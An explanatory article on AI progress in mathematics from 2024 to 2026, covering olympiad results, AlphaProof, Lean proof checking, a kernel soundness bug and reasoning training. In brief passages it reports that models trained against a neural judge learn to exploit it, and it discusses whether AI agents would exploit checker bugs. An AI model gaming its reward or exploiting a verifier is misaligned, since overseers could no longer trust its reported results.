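# AI in mathematics from olympiad silver to open conjectures (2024 to 2026), and what the pace says about AI progress

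## Olympiad problems, open conjectures and how an AI proof is checked

Between 2024 and 2026, AI systems went from solving competition problems to proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. In July 2024 a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for pre-university students. A year later, language models writing in ordinary prose reached gold-medal level. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

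### What an olympiad score measures

The IMO began in 1959 and now draws more than 600 students, all under 20, from over 110 countries. They get four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days, without books or calculators. Each problem is worth up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. The problems need only secondary-school algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, but they are so hard that in some years, according to the IMO's description of the contest, at most one student solves all six. A correct answer without a complete argument doesn't earn full marks, though partial progress can earn some.

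There is no fixed score for a medal. Under IMO's *Regulations*, the jury of team leaders awards the medals after the contest. Normally at most half the contestants get one, with golds, silvers and bronzes in a ratio of about 1:2:3. That works out at roughly one contestant in twelve for gold, and the cutoff moves with the difficulty of the paper. In 2024 it stood at 29 points, which 58 of 609 contestants reached, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The company's system scored 28: four perfect solutions and nothing on the other two problems. One point of partial credit on a fifth problem would have made it gold. (AI systems receive no medals; "silver-medal level" means a score that would have earned a human contestant one.)

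### Answers, proofs and open problems

A program can mark some mathematical questions by comparing the final answer with a stored one. For example, the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5 is 1, and a computer can mark that answer instantly. But it will also give full credit to anyone who guessed correctly, and a blind guess among the five possible remainders is right one time in five.

An olympiad problem requires a proof, an argument that covers every case, and somebody has to read it. Team leaders and coordinators mark each solution separately against an agreed scheme, then settle on a score together. Contestants know that a proof exists and that school mathematics is enough to find it, because countries submit solutions with the problems they propose.

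Nobody knows the answer to an open problem. A conjecture, which is a claim that mathematicians believe is true, may turn out to be false, or its proof may need theory that no one has invented yet. Success rates are also harder to measure than at an olympiad, where the result counts failures as well as successes. If a company tries its model on a thousand open problems and announces ten solutions, outsiders can work out the 1% success rate only if the company discloses the other 990 attempts.

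Whether a conjecture is proved or refuted also matters. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a rule applied repeatedly to a positive whole number. If the number is even, it is halved, and if it is odd, it is tripled and 1 is added. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, and the conjecture is that every starting number reaches 1. As of July 2026, extensive testing had found no exception, but this does not prove the conjecture, because the next number tested might be one. A proof has to cover infinitely many numbers at once, whereas a single counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture.

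Counterexamples are usually much easier to check than proofs. If someone found a starting number whose Collatz sequence entered a loop that didn't include 1, anyone with a computer could confirm it in moments. A sequence that grew without bound would also refute the conjecture, but showing that it did so would itself require a proof. Finding a counterexample may take great ingenuity, but the search has a clear target, which suits machines.

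### How a language model gets to a solution

A language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. It writes a solution one small piece of text at a time, each based on everything before it, including its own working so far. This procedure does not guarantee that each line follows logically from the last. Models that work in prose can produce steps that look plausible but are wrong, which Google DeepMind gave as its reason for using a formal language in 2024.

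Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model against that tendency. The model attempts a problem many times, and an automatic check gives each attempt a reward *r*, which is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average of *r* over many problems, which makes the kinds of working that led to a pass more likely. No human has to write out a worked solution, but the problems have to span a range of difficulty, because a model that fails every attempt at a problem learns nothing from it.

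What the model learns depends on which part of its work is checked. If only the final answer is checked, a muddled argument that reaches the right number earns the same reward as a sound one. Checking the whole proof avoids this, but it requires problems in a form that a computer can process, and people had written few of those. Google DeepMind therefore used a language model to translate about a million prose problems into formal statements. Its system AlphaProof then practised on these statements and trained on every proof that passed the check.

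Test-time compute is the computation a model uses on a problem after training. A model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of working, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that gets a problem right only 1% of the time therefore has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 tries. Real attempts are not independent, because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes, and a success is useful only if someone can pick out the roughly three correct attempts from the 297 wrong ones. An exact checker makes this easy, but without one the extra attempts mostly give people more to read.

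Working time is a poor measure for comparing AI systems with people, because it leaves out how many machines were running. The 2024 system needed up to three days for some of its olympiad solutions, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. When OpenAI released several hundred mathematical papers in October 2026, it gave an average working time of three hours per result, a figure that Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) repeats.

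### A proof in Lean

Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft in 2013. Mathematicians have since built a shared library for it called Mathlib. The library holds nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A new proof can use anything in the library.

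Here is a small theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even, with its proof:

```
import Mathlib

theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line loads Mathlib. The line that starts with `theorem` states that if two natural numbers (ℕ) *m* and *n* are both even, then *m* + *n* is even. The labels `hm` and `hn` name the assumptions that *m* is even and that *n* is even, so the proof can refer to them. Everything after `by` is the proof.

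In Mathlib, "even" means "equal to some number plus itself". The first `obtain` line uses the assumption that *m* is even to get a number *a* with *m* = *a* + *a*. The next line does the same for *n* and gets *b*. The last line gives *a* + *b* as the number whose double is *m* + *n*, and `omega`, an automatic routine for whole-number arithmetic, confirms that *m* + *n* = (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*). If the last line gave *a* + *a* instead, Lean would reject the proof.

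Lean also has a placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`, which lets people write a statement first and leave the proof for later or for someone else. A checking tool from the company Axiom Math, documented in AXLE's *verify proof*, relies on this separation. The user submits one file with the theorem and a `sorry`, and a second file with the proposed proof.

### What the checker guarantees

Lean's kernel, a small program, must accept every proof before it counts. It applies the same rules to proofs written by people and by language models. Lee points out in *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026) that an accepted proof establishes only the formal statement, relative to the axioms and assumptions behind it. Lean can list those axioms. An ordinary theorem should rest on at most three standard ones, and a `sorry` in the supporting files appears as an additional axiom.

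*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated code in the same class as malicious code written to fool the user, and recommends a stricter routine for both. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. A tool then builds the proposed proof in isolation, exports it as plain data, checks the data with Lean's kernel, an independent checker, or both, and compares the theorem proved with the one in the trusted file.

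On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. It was wrong, but Lean accepted it, and it contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) traces the error to a missing check in Lean's kernel. The main outside checker, nanoda, also passed the false proof, because the week-old version in use had an unrelated bug. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

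Paulson was pessimistic after the episode because he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. De Moura argues that the false proof needed different bugs in two programs at once, which is a demanding condition. Lean's developers have since reduced the risk further. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that in October 2026 they began shipping con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own consistency. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the compiler may still have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) adds that he had yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Breitner supervised the building of con-leche, so he is not a neutral source, but a false acceptance seems unlikely for a proof that has passed several current checkers.

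### What people still have to check

The more likely problem is that the formal statement doesn't mean what everyone thinks it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A Lean version written for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

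Someone will notice a mistake of that sort sooner or later, since no one can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because its proof will be valid but won't establish the intended result. Buzzard found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only one of the paper's corollaries.

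Checking that a formal statement says what it should can take a lot of work. Axiom Math's formal version of the classification of finite simple groups rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November 2026, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is evidence that the statement isn't false, but much weaker evidence that it isn't too weak.

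The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because mathematicians had put the statement into Mathlib well before there was a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that included this work. When Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, others could therefore confirm what the code proved without relying on his word. Volunteers compiled the code, two tools compared its final theorem with Mathlib's statement, and several checkers went through the proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Hardly anyone can have read all the code, but nobody needed to read it to establish that the theorem is true.

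Proofs on that scale exist because of autoformalization, the machine translation of prose mathematics into a formal language. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years, according to Hales, who proved the theorem. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

However, the word covers two different jobs, which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. In the first, people have already fixed the formal statement, and the machine uses a prose proof as a guide to finding some proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the machine must translate every definition and step without changing its meaning. Success at the first doesn't establish that the prose proof is correct, because the machine may have repaired a faulty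 step or taken a different route. Their main example is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, where they argue that the Lean and written versions don't correspond. If they are right, the formal theorem is still proved, but the paper that people would read to understand it is in doubt. They also prove that no algorithm can solve the general problem of faithful translation. That result concerns all possible texts, and a mathematician can still compare one Lean statement with one printed theorem.

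### Why people watch mathematics, and why it may mislead

This explains much of the attention mathematics gets as a sign of AI progress. A formal proof of a statement fixed in advance either passes or fails, whereas judges can disagree about the quality of a model's essay. An outsider can rerun the check without trusting the company that announced the result. If the problem is a decades-old open conjecture, the model also cannot have found the answer in its training data.

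But the same exactness also helps the models improve, because exact checking provides the reward in training and picks out the one good attempt among hundreds. Few other kinds of work can be checked this exactly, so AI may progress unusually fast in mathematics, and how far the ability carries over to other fields is disputed. Even software, probably the most similar field, often depends on manual review or partial testing, as de Moura noted in *Verified Collaboration* (2025). Programmers can use Lean to prove that their code meets a specification, and AI has made this much easier. Drawing on their work at a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus report in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the hard part is now writing the specification. Nobody has such a specification for a medical treatment plan or a choice of research direction.

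## Silver-medal score in July 2024: AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

Google DeepMind scored 28 points at the 2024 IMO using two separate programs. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory. Each pairs a neural network, which suggests what to try next, with a conventional program that allows only valid steps. The geometry program is older and easier to understand.

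### AlphaGeometry

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, January 2024) described the first AlphaGeometry. The system's core is a symbolic deduction engine, which contains no neural network. The engine starts from the facts in the problem and applies fixed rules of geometry to derive every new fact it can, until it reaches the goal or can derive no more. It also does algebra on angles, ratios and lengths. For example, if *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *a* − *d* = *d* − *c*, then *b* and *d* both lie halfway between *a* and *c*, so the engine records that *b* = *d*.

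This isn't enough for many olympiad problems, because their proofs use points that aren't in the problem statement. Suppose a triangle has AB = AC, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. One proof adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so their angles match too. The engine has no rule for adding D, and there are infinitely many other points one could add. The language model proposed these auxiliary constructions. After each one, the engine worked out everything that followed, and if that didn't include the goal, the model proposed another.

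Very few geometry proofs existed in a form that a computer could use for training, so Trinh and colleagues made their own. They generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, ran the engine on them, and traced each new fact back to the premises it needed. In one example, the premises describe a triangle ABC in which the perpendiculars from B and C to the opposite sides cross at H. The engine deduces that HA is perpendicular to BC. Its proof uses the two points where the perpendiculars meet the sides, but the theorem can be stated without naming them. Moving those points from the premises into the proof therefore produces a training example of auxiliary construction. After 72 hours on 100,000 processors, the team had 100 million different theorems with proofs, and about 9 million of the proofs used at least one auxiliary construction.

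AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 IMO problems in a test set, while the engine alone solved 14. Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry* reports that Evan Chen, a former olympiad gold medallist who evaluated some of the proofs, called the work "impressive because it's both verifiable and clean".

How much the language model contributed to this is less clear. Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method, an older technique that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations, solved only 10 of the problems. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) combined it with AlphaGeometry's own engine and solved 21 without a language model. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) then found that adding points at random was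 enough to solve 25.

| Method | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Wu's method, as Trinh and colleagues reported it | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| The engine with rules of thumb that people wrote | 18 |
| The engine with Wu's method, as Sinha and colleagues ran it | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Extra points chosen at random | 25 |
| Average gold medallist, from rescaled contest scores | 25.9 |
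| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | 27 |

AlphaGeometry solved its 25 problems, but the later results make that score weaker evidence of mathematical insight. A solver clearly needs to add extra points to the diagram, but how it picks them seems to matter less, as long as it can try many and has a good engine to test each one.

### What version 2 changed

The geometry problem at the 2024 contest asks for a proof that two angles add up to 180°. AlphaGeometry's original language couldn't express such a sum, so the first version could not have attempted the problem. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes an extended language that can express these equations, statements about moving points, and questions that ask for an unknown angle. The extended language covered 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000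 to 2024, up from 66%. It still excluded inequalities, three-dimensional figures and problems with an unspecified number of points.

The engine also became much faster, finishing a 25-problem benchmark in 3.4 seconds instead of about 1,180. Speed matters because every suggested construction requires another run of the engine. The team trained new language models, based on Google's Gemini, on about 300 million synthetic theorems, and half of the proofs now included auxiliary constructions. Several searches ran in parallel, and each one that failed saved any generally useful facts to a database the others could use.

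The finished system solved 42 of 50 problems, compared with 27 for its predecessor and an estimated 40.9 for an average gold medallist. The 50 came from 45 contest problems, some of which the team split in two. The system depended heavily on search. On 26 problems that needed an auxiliary construction, the models solved 2 when limited to their single most likely suggestion and 9 when allowed 32 varied suggestions.

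At the contest, AlphaGeometry 2 solved the problem 19 seconds after receiving it in the program's formal language. The problem concerns a triangle ABC and the centre I of its inscribed circle. The program added a point E on line BI such that AEB is a right angle, which produces several pairs of similar triangles. A human solution in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2024) instead adds the reflection of A through I.

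### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

AlphaProof works in Lean, which can express far more mathematics than the geometry language. Google DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. The system combines a language model with AlphaZero, the company's algorithm that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof treats an unfinished proof as a position and the next proof step as a move, and it wins if Lean accepts the completed proof.

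In the earlier proof that two even numbers have an even sum, the opening position contains two assumptions, that *m* and *n* are even, and the goal, that *m* + *n* is even. The first `obtain` line is a move to a new position, which also contains a number *a* with *m* = *a* + *a*. Thousands of other moves would have been legal, but most would not have helped prove the goal.

Like a chess program, AlphaProof has to estimate which moves are promising. It does this with a neural network that first learned from Lean's existing library, according to Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo*, a blog post that draws on a talk by Thomas Hubert, one of the system's lead developers. A tree search uses the network's estimates to look several steps ahead, mostly along the most promising lines.

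A chess player needs only one good move, but a proof step can split the goal into parts that all need proving. A common example is proof by induction, which requires showing that a claim holds for 0 and that whenever it holds for *n*, it also holds for *n* + 1. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a post by the developer Julian Schrittwieser, explains that AlphaProof scores such a split by its hardest part. Proving only the easy part of an induction therefore does little to raise the score.

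A Go program can generate its own practice games, but AlphaProof needed problems, which came from about a million prose problems that a Gemini model had translated into Lean. Nature Asia (2025) reports 80 million formal statements, or about 80 per problem if they all came from the same million. The translations didn't have to be faithful because, as Lemmata points out, a mistranslated problem is still a problem in Lean, and AlphaProof could try to disprove it if it was false. AlphaProof trained on its accepted proofs and disproofs for weeks before the contest. The company didn't say in its announcement how many machines it had used.

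AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. For each problem it couldn't yet solve, it generated variations, tried to prove them, and trained on its successes until it could prove the original. This goes further than ordinary test-time compute because the network changes while it works on the problem. Hubert's talk suggests that this training was crucial.

Four of the six contest problems required an answer as well as a proof. For these, another Gemini model that could run Python code generated hundreds of candidate answers. The right answer was among them every time, according to a passage from the *Nature* paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025). AlphaProof still had to find the right candidate and prove it.

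### The contest

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions. They gave full marks for Problems 1, 2, 4 and 6, and no marks for the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5.

The system worked under different conditions from the students. It took up to three days on a problem, and people translated the problem statements into formal language by hand. The translation probably mattered less than the extra time, since restating a problem doesn't solve it. But automatic translation wasn't reliable enough to replace the people. In Chervonyi and colleagues' later test, Gemini correctly translated 33 of 44 geometry problems.

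Problem 5 shows how hard the translation could be. A snail called Turbo wants to cross a grid with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no two monsters share a column. Whenever Turbo meets a monster, he goes back to the top, but he remembers what he has seen. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing, which is three. The question is easy to understand, but a Lean version has to define a strategy as a rule that takes everything Turbo has learned so far and returns his next path. Lemmata reports that the team apparently needed more than a day to write the statement down. AlphaProof then made no progress on it, even though 3 was among the candidate answers.

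About a third of the students got full marks on Problem 5, but only five did on Problem 6, which AlphaProof solved. How hard a problem was for people was therefore a poor guide to whether the system could solve it. The system was weakest at combinatorics.

According to Hubert, the team thought AlphaProof might be close to an intermediate result on Problem 3 that would earn the one point it needed for gold. They let it run for an extra day, but it didn't reach that result.

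### Problem 2, step by step

Problem 2 asks for which pairs of positive whole numbers (*a*, *b*) this sequence eventually stops changing:

gcd(*a*^*n* + *b*, *b*^*n* + *a*), for *n* = 1, 2, 3, …

Here gcd means the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides both. If *a* = *b* = 1, every term is gcd(2, 2) = 2, so that pair works. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the sequence alternates between 3 and 1 forever, so that pair fails. After a few more trials, one might guess that (1, 1) is the only pair that works. Proving it is much harder, because there are infinitely many other pairs to rule out.

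The trick is to consider *M* = *ab* + 1, which does not appear in the problem. The argument below follows Chen's notes but shortens the last step.

Suppose the sequence settles. Neither *a* nor *b* shares a factor with *M*, because *M* is one more than their product. Euler's theorem then gives arbitrarily large exponents *n* for which *a*^*n* and *b*^*n* both leave remainder 1 when divided by *M*. We can choose such an *n* large enough that the terms numbered *n* − 1 and *n* are equal.

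For term *n* − 1, multiplying *a*^(*n*−1) + *b* by *a* gives *a*^*n* + *ab*. Since *a*^*n* leaves remainder 1 when divided by *M*, and *ab* is *M* − 1, *M* divides the sum. Because *a* shares no factor with *M*, *M* also divides *a*^(*n*−1) + *b*. The same argument works with *a* and *b* swapped, so *M* divides the whole term.

Term *n* has the same value, so *M* divides it too, and therefore divides *a*^*n* + *b*. The numbers *a*^*n* + *b* and *b* + 1 leave the same remainder when divided by *M*, so *ab* + 1 divides *b* + 1. A number can't divide a smaller positive one, so *a* must be 1. By symmetry, *b* is 1 as well.

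The hard part is thinking of *M*, and each step after that is routine. When Chen wrote the notes, the day after the announcement, nobody seemed to know a solution that avoided *M*. Chen explains the choice of *M* by pretending that *n* can be −1. The two numbers are then 1/*a* + *b* and 1/*b* + *a*, which equal (*ab* + 1)/*a* and (*ab* + 1)/*b*.

AlphaProof found the idea of considering *ab* + 1 without a hint. Its proof closely follows one of the official solutions, though it derives what would follow if *ab* + 1 divided the terms before proving that it does. Lemmata later gave the problem about a dozen times to o4-mini-high, an OpenAI language model, which never solved it. When given the hint to consider *ab* + 1, the model produced a valid proof in prose. That fits the view that this single idea makes the problem hard.

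### What impressed mathematicians and what didn't

Gowers said that the ability to find such a non-obvious construction was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Wieser (2024) announced the result for the team on the Lean community's forum, in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*. Kevin Buzzard asked there whether anyone could claim a silver medal after spending three days on a problem, since students would have solved far more with that much time. But he was satisfied that AlphaProof had found the answers itself. If people had supplied them, he wrote, he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds".

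Buzzard's objection about time is fair if the question is whether AlphaProof was as good as a silver medallist. It matters less to someone who only wants the proof, although that person would also need the hardware. As Luigi Massacci pointed out in the same thread, Google can do far more computation in an hour than a mathematician with a laptop.

AlphaProof's proofs were strange, and Floris van Doorn called them "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing". The one for Problem 2 starts with an induction on the number 12, written as (10)+2, and the whole substantive argument is in the base case. Kim Morrison took this as a sign that AlphaProof had learned mainly from interacting with Lean and much less from human proofs. That seems right, because training rewarded any proof that Lean accepted, with no penalty for pointless steps.

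The solution to Problem 6 raises a more serious doubt. The problem concerns functions *f* on the rational numbers for which, given any *x* and *y*, at least one of two equations holds. Contestants had to find the largest possible number of different values of *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*), which is 2. A human solver would typically start by proving general facts about *f*, such as *f*(0) = 0, and build on them. As far as Lemmata could tell, AlphaProof proved nothing general about *f*. It applied the equations repeatedly and worked through a very long list of cases. Lemmata concluded that the system could grind out solutions but showed no sign of doing interesting mathematics. This may be too harsh given Problem 2, and three problems are a small sample. Still, AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6, the hardest problem it solved, is not good evidence of creativity.

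Mathematicians disagreed most about what the result meant for research. Buzzard was pessimistic, arguing that olympiad problems need only a small, well-defined list of techniques and that the interesting conjectures in his field couldn't yet even be stated in Lean. Gowers told the *New York Times* that a useful research tool "can't be all that far away". Morrison thought a prover could help even if nobody understood its proofs, because mathematicians working on a big problem often want to know whether a smaller claim is true before building on it.

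David Silver, Google DeepMind's vice-president of reinforcement learning, made a stronger claim to the same newspaper, saying that this type of AI could "scale indefinitely" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *From Google DeepMind (it’s happening)*, 2024). The contest couldn't show whether he was right. More computation would allow a longer search, but the team had already given Problem 3 an extra day without success, and someone still had to formalize each new area of mathematics in Lean.

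Buzzard also wondered what could replace the IMO as a test. He noted that Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so the next competition could be to prove it, "but everyone knows this is ridiculous". Alpöge released a proof two years and four months later. Myers more modestly proposed running such systems on open problems with elementary statements. He didn't expect much from the systems yet, but he thought that a few problems in a list of 1,000 probably had simple solutions that people had missed.

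## Language models learn to reason in prose, September 2024 to June 2025

AlphaProof could work only on problems that someone had translated into Lean. The models that reached gold-medal level a year later were general language models rather than specialized provers, and they read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in prose. The change came from training models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent model trained this way, o1, in September 2024, seven weeks after AlphaProof's result.

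OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports o1's scores on the AIME, a 15-question qualifying exam for the US olympiad. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it. On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o, the company's previous model, averaged 12%, while o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per question. o1 reached 83% when its most common answer from 64 attempts at each question was counted, and 93% when a trained scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts.

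Voting helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can get the most votes even on a question the model usually gets wrong. But voting does little for a model that is hardly ever right, such as GPT-4o, which reached only 13% with 64 votes.

OpenAI published almost nothing about how it trained o1, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. But in *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024), a thread on the Lean community's forum, Jason Rute wrote within hours that the approach resembled what worked for theorem provers: search at test time plus self-improvement through reinforcement learning. The big difference was that no checker verified the steps.

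### The training loop

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its full method for training a model to reason in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with a model that had only learned to predict text, trained it without showing it any worked solutions, and called the result R1-Zero.

For each question, the model writes 16 responses, each with its reasoning first and its final answer in a marked place. A simple program marks the answer with a reward of 1 or 0. (A second reward, for putting the reasoning and the answer where they belong, is left out here.) Each response then gets a score, its "advantage", which measures how it did relative to the other 15:

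*A* = (*r* − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If only one response were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. A model learns nothing from a question it always fails or always solves, because every reward then equals the mean.

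The update then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Imagine that the model knows just two ways to start the problem. Factoring, which it tries 25% of the time, always leads to the right answer, and expanding never does. In a crude version of the update, the logarithm of the odds of factoring goes up by

(4 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 12 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 16 ≈ 0.43

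The factors 0.75 and 0.25 reflect how strongly a change in the odds affects the log-probability of each kind of response. The odds of factoring were 1 to 3, and this update raises its probability from 25% to 34%. A second round raises it to about 45% and a third round to 58%, without anyone telling the model that factoring is the better method.

Real updates are far smaller and adjust billions of parameters at once. The full formula also limits the credit for changing a response's probability in one go, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, which the team replaced every 400 steps. The advantage applies to the whole response, so training reinforces a useless paragraph in a correct solution along with the step that mattered. This presumably averages out over millions of responses.

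R1-Zero trained for 10,400 of these steps, each with 32 questions, and generated about 5.3 million responses in total. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when a vote among 16 attempts decided each answer.

The responses also became much longer, although the reward did not depend on length. The model increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. Training reinforced these behaviors because they led to correct answers more often. The team had capped responses at 32,768 tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). When they doubled the cap after 8,200 steps, both the length and the score jumped.

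R1-Zero's output was unpleasant to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-argument. For the released model, R1, the team first trained on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on selected responses. They also rewarded the model for sticking to one language, which made it slightly worse at solving problems. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, hardly better than R1-Zero, so nearly all of its mathematical ability came from R1-Zero's simple training loop.

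The model's reasoning came from both the training loop and whatever was in the model already. DeepSeek had trained the original model on text that contained a lot of mathematics. Some of the web pages in that text also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. Guo and colleagues think that the pretrained model had great potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation brought it out.

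### Was progress slowing down?

These models appeared during an argument about whether AI was reaching a plateau. For several years companies had improved language models mainly through pretraining, the initial training on text, using more text and computation for each generation. In November 2024 several news outlets reported that the latest and largest pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains than earlier ones. If scale had driven most of the progress, these reports suggested that progress would slow.

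The reply was that reasoning training offered another way to improve models. With o1, OpenAI had published two charts of AIME accuracy, which rose with the amount of reinforcement learning in one and with the time the model spent thinking in the other. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, concluded that thinking time could replace extra training surprisingly well. OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling this method were quite different from those on pretraining, but didn't specify them. Judging by R1's loop, one difference may be that the method needs problems with checkable answers, and the model generates the rest of the text itself.

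*o1* (2024), an online profile of the model, quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who wrote on release day that o1 thought for seconds but that the company was aiming for hours, days and even weeks. Brown acknowledged that longer thinking would cost more, but asked what people would pay for "a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis."

There were good reasons to doubt that the new method would achieve so much. Both of OpenAI's charts plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy took several times as much computation as the one before. The loop also depended on a reliable check. Guo and colleagues had avoided using a neural network to judge mathematical reasoning because, in their experience, a model trained for a long time learns to exploit such a judge. They saw no good solution yet for tasks like writing, where no simple rule can decide the reward.

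I think the two sides were partly arguing past each other.

The prediction that models would stop improving failed quickly, at least in mathematics. When OpenAI released o3, the successor to o1, in April 2025, it said in *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* that it had put about ten times as much computation into both training and thinking, and was still seeing gains. The success of another method doesn't contradict the reports that pretraining was yielding less, which may well have been right.

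### FrontierMath and the o3 score

By then the AIME was nearly useless for comparing the best models. The smaller o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 exam when it could run Python code, although OpenAI warned in its announcement that a computer makes the exam much easier.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, had announced a far harder test, FrontierMath, in November 2024. *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that more than 70 mathematicians helped build it. Its problems are original and mostly unpublished, so models can't have read the solutions online. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can reason at length and run code before submitting a short Python function that returns the answer, so a program can mark it.

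Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student. Epoch later added Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems written by professors and postdocs. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch's description of these problems, which it expected to remain difficult, "with some potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades". Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4.

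OpenAI announced on December 20, 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when most rival models scored about 2%. This was the most striking evidence yet for reasoning in prose. But the released o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported.

Both the model and the test had changed in the meantime. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch as saying that the benchmark grew from 180 problems in its November version to 290 in its February version. It also quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, as saying that every released version used less computation than the one it had tested.

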